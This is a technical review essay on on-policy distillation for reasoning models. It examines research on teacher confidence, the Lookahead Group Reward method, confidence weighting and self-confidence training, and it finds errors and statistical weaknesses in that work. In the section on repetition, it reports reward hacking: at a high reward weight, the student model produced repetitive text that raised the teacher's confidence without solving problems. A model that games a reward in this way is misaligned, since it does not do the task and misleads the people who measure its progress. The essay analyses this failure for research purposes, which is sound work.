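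*Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) reports the teacher's peak probability during a training run that failed. The student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had never learned to write long derivations. Training with the teacher, JustRL-1.5B, discouraged it from answering early, so its answers became longer and then incoherent. The teacher's peak probability was much lower late in those answers than near the start.

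To check whether the text had become worse, Hong and colleagues had the original student finish prefixes written by later versions of itself. At training step 50, short prefixes were slightly easier to finish than the original student's own, but long ones were harder. As training went on, the difficulty appeared earlier and earlier in the answers. So the text got worse in the same run in which the teacher became less confident deep in the student's answers, although they didn't compare confidence and success prefix by prefix.

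Hong and colleagues also followed one fixed set of prefixes from training batch 41. The training loss on these fell from 0.79 to 0.06, and the entropy, which must be the student's because the teacher doesn't change, fell from 4.99 to 3.99. At 3.99, the student was still as uncertain as if choosing between 54 equally likely tokens. They describe the teacher as uncertain on these prefixes too, so the student had mostly learned to copy the teacher's uncertainty.

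Low confidence was a reasonable warning here, because the text had broken down and almost anything could come next. A fluent derivation with one wrong step is a harder case, since the teacher may assign high probability to tokens that continue the error.

### The branch-viability test

*When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) is the most direct test of whether uncertainty reveals bad guidance at particular tokens. It examines whether the tokens an uncertain teacher favours can still lead to the right answer.

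They used one model, Qwen3-4B, with two prompts. As the student it received only the problem, and as the teacher it also received the correct final answer. The test had five steps:

1. The student answered 84 problems from MATH-500, AIME'24 and AIME'25. Only correct answers stayed in the test, which left 62 problems.
2. The teacher read each correct answer, and the researchers chose up to five positions where its entropy was high, at least 64 tokens apart.
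3. At each position, they took the teacher's three most likely next tokens.
4. They added each token in turn to the student's text up to that point. The model then finished the answer six times with the student's prompt.
5. They called the position viable if at least two of the three tokens led to the right answer at least 75% of the time, and unreliable if all three did so less than 40% of the time. They left out everything in between.

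The fourth step had to use the student's prompt because a model that has seen the answer can recover from almost any token. Excluding one problem that had only in-between positions left 61 problems, with 271 viable positions and 8 unreliable ones.

The teacher was unsure at all 279 positions, but its leading alternatives still worked at 97% of them, so low confidence was nearly always harmless on correct answers.

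Liu, Wang and colleagues next tested which scores could identify the 8 unreliable positions. They used AUROC, which pairs each unreliable position with each of the 271 viable ones and gives the share of these 2,168 pairs in which the unreliable position has the higher score. Before ranking the positions, they subtracted each problem's average score so that a problem with high entropy throughout wouldn't distort the result.

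| Score | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.51 | 0.50 to 0.84 |
| Mutual information | 0.51 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| Dirichlet precision | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| Entropy over the 16 likeliest tokens | 0.57 | 0.51 to 0.72 |
| Closeness to the start of the answer | 0.83 | 0.66 to 0.95 |

Mutual information and Dirichlet precision come from running the teacher five times with some of its internal values randomly switched off. Both reflect how much its predictions vary between runs.

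None of the uncertainty scores did much better than guessing, while position in the answer ordered about 1,800 of the 2,168 pairs correctly. But there were only 8 unreliable positions, so moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.125. The interval for predictive entropy reaches 0.84, so the data don't rule out that it works as well as position in the answer.

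The intervals look odd because none has a lower limit below 0.50. With 8 cases, resampling the problems should often push a score near chance below that value. Perhaps the analysis reverses any score that does worse than guessing, which would make the weak scores look slightly better than they are.

This is also a poor test of peak probability, for three reasons. The researchers measured entropy and related scores, which can rank positions differently from the peak. They chose only positions where entropy was already high, and this narrower range makes it harder for entropy to separate good positions from bad ones. They also required the second most likely token to have at least a tenth of the top token's probability, so no peak in the test could be above about 0.91, which excludes the confident errors that matter most for the proxy.

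The teacher's uncertainty was also unusual because the teacher had access to the answer. A teacher without the answer might be uncertain because it can't solve the problem, and that kind of uncertainty could be a better sign of bad guidance.

The definition of an unreliable position also gives an advantage to predictors based on how far into the answer a token is. Suppose the model solves a problem 30% of the time but happened to get it right in the first step. Near the start of that answer, any sensible token will lead to success about 30% of the time, so the position counts as unreliable even if the teacher's suggestions are as good as possible. Near the end, nearly every continuation succeeds because a correct derivation is almost complete. Subtracting each problem's average score doesn't fix this, because the cutoffs of 75% and 40% are the same for every problem.

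Peak probability would be easy to add to this protocol. The researchers already know how often each forced token leads to the right answer, so they would only need to record the teacher's peak probability just after it. Comparing tokens at the same position would then test the ranking that Liu and colleagues rely on. The test would also need incorrect answers, because most tokens succeed on correct ones, leaving little variation in success to predict.

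### Early and late tokens

Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that teachers are more reliable later in an answer, but in the handoff experiment teachers got worse as the student's text got longer. These results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the branch-viability test used only correct answers, while the handoff experiment, as Liu and colleagues describe it, didn't select prefixes by outcome. Its long prefixes could therefore contain mistakes that the teacher would have to detect and correct. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* reports a pattern that fits both results, in which completion accuracy falls on incorrect answers and holds up on correct ones.

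The handoff experiment also measures position in tokens, while the branch-viability test measures it as the share of the answer already written. Token 1,500 is early in a 15,000-token answer, but token 1,350 is late in a 1,500-token answer. A teacher could therefore become less reliable with every thousand tokens and still do better near the end of each correct answer than near its beginning.

Success also means different things in the handoff experiment and the branch-viability test. In the handoff experiment, the teacher finishes the answer itself. In the branch-viability test, it only suggests the next token, and the model has to finish without the information the teacher had. Hong and colleagues compared their failing student with the teacher at points where the student could either answer or continue reasoning. When the student at step 100 continued reasoning, it reached a correct answer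 only 8% of the time, while the teacher, continuing from the same prefixes, did so 60% of the time. A teacher may therefore recommend a step from which it could reach the correct answer but the student can't.

The disagreement still matters for training because it leads to opposite advice. Zu and colleagues train only on the first fifth of each answer, while Liu, Wang and colleagues give later tokens more weight. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* trains on all of each correct answer and only the beginning of each incorrect one, which requires knowing the outcome. Peak probability could replace that knowledge if it showed, partway through a single answer, whether the student had already gone wrong. The averages in these experiments are compatible with that but don't test it.

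## Using teacher confidence as a training signal

Liu and colleagues also use the teacher's peak probability to train the student. Their method, Lookahead Group Reward (LGR), adds a term to the distillation loss that steers the student towards tokens after which the teacher is confident. This reward could improve the student even if it doesn't measure distance from the competent region, so the training results need a separate explanation.

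### How Lookahead Group Reward works

The method acts only where the student's entropy is above 0.2, which is about the entropy of a 95/5 split between two tokens. Early in training 15 to 25% of positions pass this threshold, and the share later settles at about 10%. At each of these positions, the method has four steps:

1. Take the student's eight most likely next tokens.
2. Add each one in turn to the prefix and read the teacher's peak probability for the token after it.
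3. Subtract the mean of the eight peaks from each peak and divide by their standard deviation.
4. Multiply the score of the token the student wrote by a weight, normally 1, and add it to that token's loss.

Suppose the student has copied out 2x + 6 = 10 and is about to begin a sentence. With these invented peaks, the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.10:

| Candidate token | Teacher's peak one step later | Score |
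|---|---|---|
| Subtract | 0.90 | +2 |
| First | 0.80 | +1 |
| To, We, Let | 0.70 each | 0 |
| So, Then, The | 0.60 each | −1 |

The sign in the fourth step appears to be wrong. If the student gives "Subtract" a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gives it 0.20, the token's ordinary cost is log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. Adding the score of 2 raises the cost to 2.41. Training reduces the probability of costly tokens, so "Subtract" would become less likely because the teacher is confident after it. Subtracting the score gives −1.59, which makes the token more likely, as intended. The printed cost also includes a constant of 1, which cancels out on average. The software presumably subtracts the score, because the average confidence reward rose during training.

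Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences in confidence, so the reward fades only when the standard deviation is about as small as the constant Liu and colleagues add to it to avoid dividing by zero. This condition is narrower than the one they give, which is that all the candidates lead to similar confidence. If the constant is 0.000001, shrinking every difference in the table a thousandfold, so that the peaks run from 0.6999 to 0.7002, leaves the scores almost unchanged.

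Computing the teacher's maximum next-token probability after the token the student actually wrote takes no extra computation, but computing it after the other candidates does. An answer of 16,000 tokens with 3,200 uncertain positions has 25,600 candidates, and the simplest method would run the teacher separately on each. Liu and colleagues instead append the candidates to the end of the answer and restrict the teacher's attention so that each candidate depends only on the text before its position in the answer. Because of memory limits, they need eight passes instead of one, but they estimate that this still takes about 970 times less computation than running the teacher separately on each candidate.

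### Does low confidence weaken the correction?

Besides the argument from distance, Liu and colleagues justify LGR on the grounds that an unsure teacher gives weak corrections. The reward for a token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If the teacher gives every token the same probability, its part of the reward can't favour one token over another.

This is correct for a uniform teacher. Their Proposition 1 extends it to other teachers by limiting how much the teacher's log-probability can vary over the tokens the student might write:

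Var[log π_T] ≤ (log |V|)² − H²

Here |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and H is the teacher's entropy. As H approaches its maximum, log |V|, the limit approaches zero.

The proof assumes that every token has a probability of at least 1/|V|. Since the probabilities sum to one, only a uniform teacher satisfies this. For example, if a teacher with a four-token vocabulary gives three tokens about 1/3 each and the last one 0.000001, the claimed limit on the variance is 1.92 − 1.21, or about 0.7. If the student splits its probability evenly between the first token and the last, the teacher's log-probability is −1.1 half the time and −13.8 the other half, so the variance is about 40.

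If the teacher's log-probabilities differ by at most R over the tokens the student might write, their variance is at most R²/4. But R can be large even when the teacher's maximum probability is low. A teacher that divides almost all its probability equally among 54 tokens has a maximum below 0.02, yet it still strongly penalises the other 150,000 or so tokens in a typical vocabulary. That penalty can keep the student from writing nonsense, even though the teacher's probabilities don't show which of the 54 tokens is best.

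High teacher confidence doesn't guarantee a strong correction. After "hypot", the teacher and student both give "enuse" almost all the probability, so the reward is close to zero. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, found that 51.7% of token rewards in one training setup had a magnitude below 0.0001. These were concentrated where the student was very confident, because the teacher usually agreed with it. Liu and colleagues' plots of individual tokens also show almost no loss where both models have a sharp peak on the same choice, and large losses where the teacher is confident and the student isn't.

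Rewarding teacher confidence could therefore lead the student to positions where it already agrees with the teacher. The variance itself, or the disagreement between the two models, would be a better target for this purpose, and both are easy to compute from probabilities that training already uses.

Proposition 2 says that once the teacher's signal vanishes, the student's own preferences get stronger and its text drifts ever farther from the teacher's. The first half has the direction wrong. Against a uniform teacher, the reverse KL is

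KL(student ‖ uniform) = log |V| − H(student)

so making it smaller raises the student's entropy. Suppose the student gives four tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The costs are log(0.7/0.25) = 1.03 for the first and log(0.1/0.25) = −0.92 for each of the others. Training makes the favourite less likely and the rest more likely until all four are equal. The paper's proof sketch even notes that the update lowers the probability of likely tokens, before concluding that it reinforces them.

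Drift could still build up if the student learns to choose tokens almost at random, because its text will soon become incoherent. In the failed run that Hong and colleagues studied, the student had mostly learned to copy its teacher's uncertainty. But the proof that drift must grow assumes that the text moves farther from the teacher's whenever the student picks a token other than the teacher's favourite. A teacher writing its own text also picks such tokens, 40% of the time at a 60/40 split, so by the same reasoning it would drift away from its own text.

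By Proposition 3, looking one step ahead can still separate candidates when the teacher's current distribution is uniform. The proof uses the three-token teacher described earlier, whose peak is close to 1 after one candidate and 1/3 after the others. The difference can't exceed 2/3 in this construction, although Liu and colleagues say it can be "arbitrarily large". The construction also doesn't require the candidate with the high peak to be the right one, so lookahead could reward a mistake that has an obvious continuation.

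### Gains on mathematics and code

LGR still improved average accuracy when Liu and colleagues tested it on five sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of programming problems, with eight answers per problem. Averaged over the six sets, a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.18% with LGR, compared with 31.57% with ordinary on-policy distillation. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 48.35%, compared with 45.78%. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts also rose, by 2.85 points for the smaller student and 6.42 points for the larger, so the reward didn't seem to make the answers less varied in a harmful way.

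For comparison, other developers trained a public version of the 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on final answers, and it averaged 50.22%. Its training differed in other ways too, so we can't tell from these scores which method is better for the same effort.

The gains depended on the maximum length of the answers in training. These are the smaller student's average scores on the AIME problems of 2024, 2025 and 2026:

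| Maximum length (tokens) | Ordinary distillation | LGR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 36.39 | 33.89 | −2.50 |
| 9,000 | 37.22 | 38.75 | +1.53 |
| 16,000 | 37.36 | 38.61 | +1.25 |
| 39,000 | 35.14 | 39.31 | +4.17 |

At 3,000 tokens, LGR did worse than ordinary distillation on all three years' problems, though Liu and colleagues say only that it gives no advantage. At 39,000 tokens, it did better on all three. About half of the difference at 39,000 tokens comes from ordinary distillation getting worse at that length, as Liu and colleagues expected if the teacher's guidance deteriorates in long answers.

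It's hard to know how much of the improvement is chance. Each year of AIME has 30 problems, so eight answers per problem make 240 answers, and each correct answer adds about 0.42 points. The 0.84-point gain on AIME'24 at 9,000 tokens is therefore two more correct answers. Two of the three LGR scores at 39,000 tokens, 36.75 and 34.92, account for the largest gains in the table, but neither is a score that 240 answers can produce. They may be averages over several evaluations, or there may be an error.

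The experiments with different weights give a rough idea of the noise. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, the reward should barely matter, and Liu and colleagues describe the results as close to ordinary distillation. Yet the average over the three years was 35.69, 1.53 points below ordinary distillation, and this drop is as large as the gain from the full weight at the same length. The paper gives no error bars, so it would take repeated runs with different random seeds to show whether the gain is real. The larger student's results are somewhat more convincing, since it improved on five of the six problem sets, four of them by more than 1.8 points.

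### Peak probability against entropy

Liu and colleagues also replaced the peak with other measures of the teacher's confidence and trained the smaller student again:

| Confidence reward | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AIME'26 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary distillation) | 45.83 | 33.75 | 32.08 | 37.22 |
| Peak probability | 46.67 | 35.42 | 34.17 | 38.75 |
| Probability of the sampled token | 43.75 | 29.17 | 32.50 | 35.14 |
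| Entropy | 42.08 | 29.58 | 25.83 | 32.50 |
| Perplexity | 37.92 | 26.67 | 26.67 | 30.42 |

They conclude that the peak is the best measure, but the other three all did worse than using no confidence reward. If confidence in general showed where a teacher's guidance is good, entropy should have helped at least a little. Instead, it lowered the average by 4.7 points.

The gap between the peak-probability and entropy rewards is also surprising because Liu and colleagues say elsewhere that the two measures rank candidates consistently. If that were true, the two rewards would mostly favour the same tokens, and the 6.25-point gap would have to come from differences in score size or from chance. If chance can produce gaps that large, the gain from peak probability means very little.

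The rankings can differ even without the temperature changes discussed earlier. Suppose one candidate leads to two tokens with probability 0.5 each, and another leads to one token with probability 0.55 and 45 tokens with probability 0.01 each.

| Next-token distribution | Peak | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| One at 0.55 and 45 at 0.01 | 0.55 | 2.40 |

The second candidate scores better on peak probability, and the first scores better on entropy. Liu and colleagues argue that entropy is noisier because irrelevant unlikely tokens can inflate it. This will sometimes be true, but a long tail of unlikely tokens could equally mean that the teacher is uncertain about the next token.

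### Repetition as a way to earn the reward

With a weight of 10, the smaller student's average fell to 31.80. The student tended to write repetitive text, which raised the teacher's confidence but didn't help solve the problem. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a reward without doing the task the reward was meant to encourage.

Comparing candidates at the same position doesn't prevent this, because inside a loop the token that continues the repetition probably scores well. At a weight of 10, a score of +2 subtracts 20 from the token's total penalty, which can easily outweigh the teacher's ordinary penalty. At a weight of 1, it subtracts only 2, so the ordinary penalty is more likely to stop the loop.

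Training on the teacher's confidence led the student to write text that was worse for solving problems. This is direct evidence against treating a high maximum next-token probability as closeness to the competent region, if that region means the prefixes from which the teacher gives good guidance. The signal may still be useful for small increases in confidence, although optimizing for it too strongly can make it misleading.

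The gains at a weight of 1 don't show that the student moved closer to the region either, because the experiment didn't measure distance. Liu and colleagues report that LGR students wrote text with a higher teacher log-probability than other distilled students did. This suggests that the text became more like the teacher's, but repetitive or formulaic text would also raise the log-probability.

A more direct test would have the teacher finish answers that LGR students had started. Liu and colleagues ran this test before and after ordinary distillation and could repeat it on the same problems after LGR. If the teacher's accuracy fell less at long lengths, that would support their explanation. Another test would shuffle the eight scores among the candidates, or compute them from the student's own maximum next-token probabilities. If a student improved as much with those rewards, the teacher's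 confidence wouldn't be the reason for the improvement.

### Weighting the teacher instead of rewarding the student

A safer use of confidence is to rely less on the teacher where it is unsure. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this with masked diffusion language models in *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models*. Such a model doesn't write from left to right. It starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps. At each step it computes a probability distribution for every hidden position, so its peak probability means much the same as a left-to-right model's.

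Sun and colleagues multiply the loss at each position, which measures how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's, by the teacher's maximum next-token probability. A loss of 0.5 counts as 0.45 if that probability is 0.9 and as 0.10 if it is 0.2. Unlike LGR, this method does not train the student to produce text that makes the teacher confident, because it treats the partial texts as fixed and adjusts only the student's predictions on them.

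They used two teachers, MDLM with 110 million parameters and Dream with 7 billion, and trained a much smaller student for each. They measured the perplexity of the students' text under a separate language model, where lower is better:

| Training | MDLM student | Dream student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written text only | 32.48 | 25.23 |
| Then the student's own text | 25.38 | 24.96 |
| With confidence weighting | 27.44 | 20.88 |
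| With weighting and an anchor | 24.75 | 19.83 |

Confidence weighting helped the Dream student a lot but made the MDLM student worse until Sun and colleagues added an anchor, a penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of the student. They didn't test the anchor without the weighting, so it isn't clear that weighting helped the MDLM student. The results may differ because a larger teacher's confidence is more reliable, but the two setups also differed in the loss and the amount of training.

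Perplexity is also a risky way to judge this method, because predictable text gets better scores and confidence weighting makes the student learn mainly from predictable positions. When Sun and colleagues added the weighting, the Dream student's score fell from 0.76 to 0.68 on MAUVE, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the distribution of generated text matches that of reference text. Its accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 35.1% to 33.1%, while its results on three other tests barely changed. Sun and colleagues describe this as trading some diversity for precision.

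They also give a theoretical reason for the weighting. For any score between 0 and B that one might give to a finished text, they limit the difference between the student's average and the teacher's:

difference ≤ B · T · κ · √(L + ε₀)

T is the number of steps, κ is a constant that depends on the loss, and L is the average weighted disagreement between the models. The last term, ε₀, is an assumed limit on the disagreement that the weighting leaves out. If w is the weight and D the disagreement at some position, L includes wD and ε₀ has to cover (1 − w)D. These add up to D, so the bound is never tighter than it would be without weighting.

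In the example with a peak of 0.2, training reduces the 0.10, and the theorem assumes the other 0.40 is harmless. Sun and colleagues call this assumption a calibration condition. They expect strong teachers to satisfy it because such teachers should rarely be unsure on text the student produces. But the condition concerns how much the two models disagree, not calibration in the usual sense.

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* weights tokens by how much the student's and teacher's distributions have differed so far in the answer, rather than by teacher confidence. Early tokens usually count for more, and later tokens count for less once the differences have built up. The paper reports a gain of 6.9 points on AIME'25 over ordinary on-policy distillation. The accumulated difference is closer to a measure of drift than the teacher's maximum probability at a single position, because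 it uses all of the student's text up to that point.

### Training on a model's own confidence

Some methods remove the teacher and reward a model for its own confidence. Ding and Zhang discuss two, Intuitor and test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). Intuitor rewards answers on which the model is more certain overall. TTRL has the model answer a question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the attempts that agree with it.

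Both can work if the model's most common answer is usually right. If a model gives the right answer to a problem in 60% of its attempts, rewarding the most common answer pushes that rate towards 100%. But if it is right in 30% of its attempts and gives one particular wrong answer in 50%, the same reward pushes the rate of right answers towards 0%. Average accuracy can therefore rise while the number of problems the model can ever solve falls.

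Ding and Zhang observed this when they ran TTRL on Qwen3-1.7B with the AIME'24 problems. Average accuracy rose from 13.44% to 19.90%, but the number of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 12 to 9 (40% to 30%). They trained and tested on the same problems and reported the best checkpoint, so the accuracy gain is probably overstated. They didn't run Intuitor, but they warn that it can make a model increasingly overconfident, based on the same reasoning about cases where the model favours a wrong answer.

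LGR is less exposed to this problem because the teacher's weights stay fixed. A model rewarded for its own confidence can raise that confidence by sharpening its distributions without changing its text much, whereas an LGR student can raise the teacher's confidence only by writing different text. The results at a reward weight of 10 show that a fixed teacher is not enough protection when the reward is strong.

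### Students trained on noisy signals

All these methods assume that a student learns more from better guidance. Ding and Zhang's main experiments, which they published in August 2026, raise doubts about that. They took 500 mathematics questions and one correct and one incorrect answer by Qwen3-1.7B to each, and computed the teacher's reward for the tokens of the final result. They called the reward noisy if it was negative for a correct result or positive for an incorrect one:

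| Teacher | Share of noisy rewards |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 30.6% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 34.7% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 50.6% |

The largest teacher gave negative rewards to 97.8% of the correct results and 96.6% of the incorrect ones, so its rewards carried almost no information about correctness. Ding and Zhang think this is because a larger teacher's writing differs more from the student's.

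They then trained the student three times, once on all its answers, once on only those with noisy rewards, and once on only those without. Accuracy on AIME'24 was about the same each time. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the sorting used only the few tokens of the final result. The teacher's rewards for the many other tokens in each answer may have been good. The answer about ice cubes in a frying pan would count as noisy by this definition, although the teacher rightly penalised the start of the mistaken reasoning.

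In their next experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they removed the teacher and gave a fixed reward of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probabilities. The student improved about as much as it did with ordinary distillation. A fixed reward of +0.2 shrank its answers to almost nothing within 40 steps.

A fixed penalty applied to every token would cancel out on average, like the constant of 1 in Liu and colleagues' formula. A penalty applied only to the student's least likely tokens moves probability from them to tokens the student chooses more often. Ding and Zhang conclude that on-policy distillation may work largely by suppressing unlikely tokens, which can be done without a teacher.

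The best version, On-Policy Self-Adaptation (OPSA), gives larger penalties where the student's entropy is higher. It raised the student's average score on three sets of competition problems from 9.62% to 35.83%, compared with 22.15% for distillation from the 4-billion-parameter teacher.

The choice of student may explain much of this. Qwen3-1.7B has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and the researchers switched it off for training. With thinking switched on, the untrained model already scored 35.24%. Its answers grew much longer during training, reaching about 12,000 tokens with the fixed penalty. The student may therefore have been recovering a way of reasoning it already had, which would explain why it didn't need good guidance. But OPSA also raised the score with thinking switched on, to 40.71%, so recovery can't be the full explanation. Liu and colleagues'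 students already wrote long derivations before distillation, so a fixed penalty would be worth testing on them.

### Teachers that fail the training problems

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, tested whether a teacher has to be able to solve the training problems. For each of two students, they chose one teacher that had received extra reinforcement learning and one that hadn't. They then collected 7,000 problems that both teachers solved and 7,000 that both failed, and ran distillation on each set. These are the changes in the student's average score on six sets of problems:

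| Student | Teacher | Trained on failed problems | Trained on solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +1.2 | +0.2 |

The choice of teacher mattered far more than whether the teacher had solved the problems. If the competent region means the prefixes from which a teacher reaches correct answers, this suggests that a student can learn a lot outside that region.

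However, Yang and colleagues gave each teacher only one attempt at each problem, so the failed set probably includes many problems that the teachers could sometimes solve. They also tested the teachers from the problem alone, not from the student's prefixes. A teacher can get the final answer wrong and still give good guidance on most of the steps.

One paper argues that a student learns two things from its teacher: which tokens to consider and where to keep several options open. To separate them, the researchers adjusted one model's temperature at each position until its entropy matched another model's, which leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. In one test, R1-Distill-1.5B was both student and teacher, but the teacher's entropy was matched to that of JustRL-1.5B. Without this change, the two would have been identical and the student would have had nothing to learn. The student gained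 2.2 points after 100 steps, compared with 4.8 when JustRL-1.5B itself was the teacher.

This is good evidence that a teacher's low-confidence positions can contain something worth learning. It also fits the finding that high-entropy tokens matter most in reinforcement learning. Confidence weighting discounts low-confidence positions, so it could remove part of the benefit.

Yang and colleagues also measured the correlation between the student's and the teacher's entropies along the student's text before training, and compared it with the later gain for ten pairs of models. The gains were largest where the correlation was lowest, and the ranking was almost perfect (0.98, where 1 is perfect). The sample is small, with ten pairs and only two different students, but the result suggests that a teacher can be too similar to its student to be useful. The student may learn very little from text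 on which the two models already agree, even if that text is well within the teacher's competent region.

LGR leaves the teacher's predictions unchanged at every prefix, so it doesn't remove this information directly. But it favours tokens after which the teacher is confident, so a student could learn to avoid places where the teacher would spread its probability over several tokens. Liu and colleagues report that the student's average entropy stayed more stable with LGR than without it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the pattern of entropy along the text distinguished successful from failed training, but average entropy didn't. Measuring that pattern in students trained with LGR would show whether their entropy is still high in the right places.
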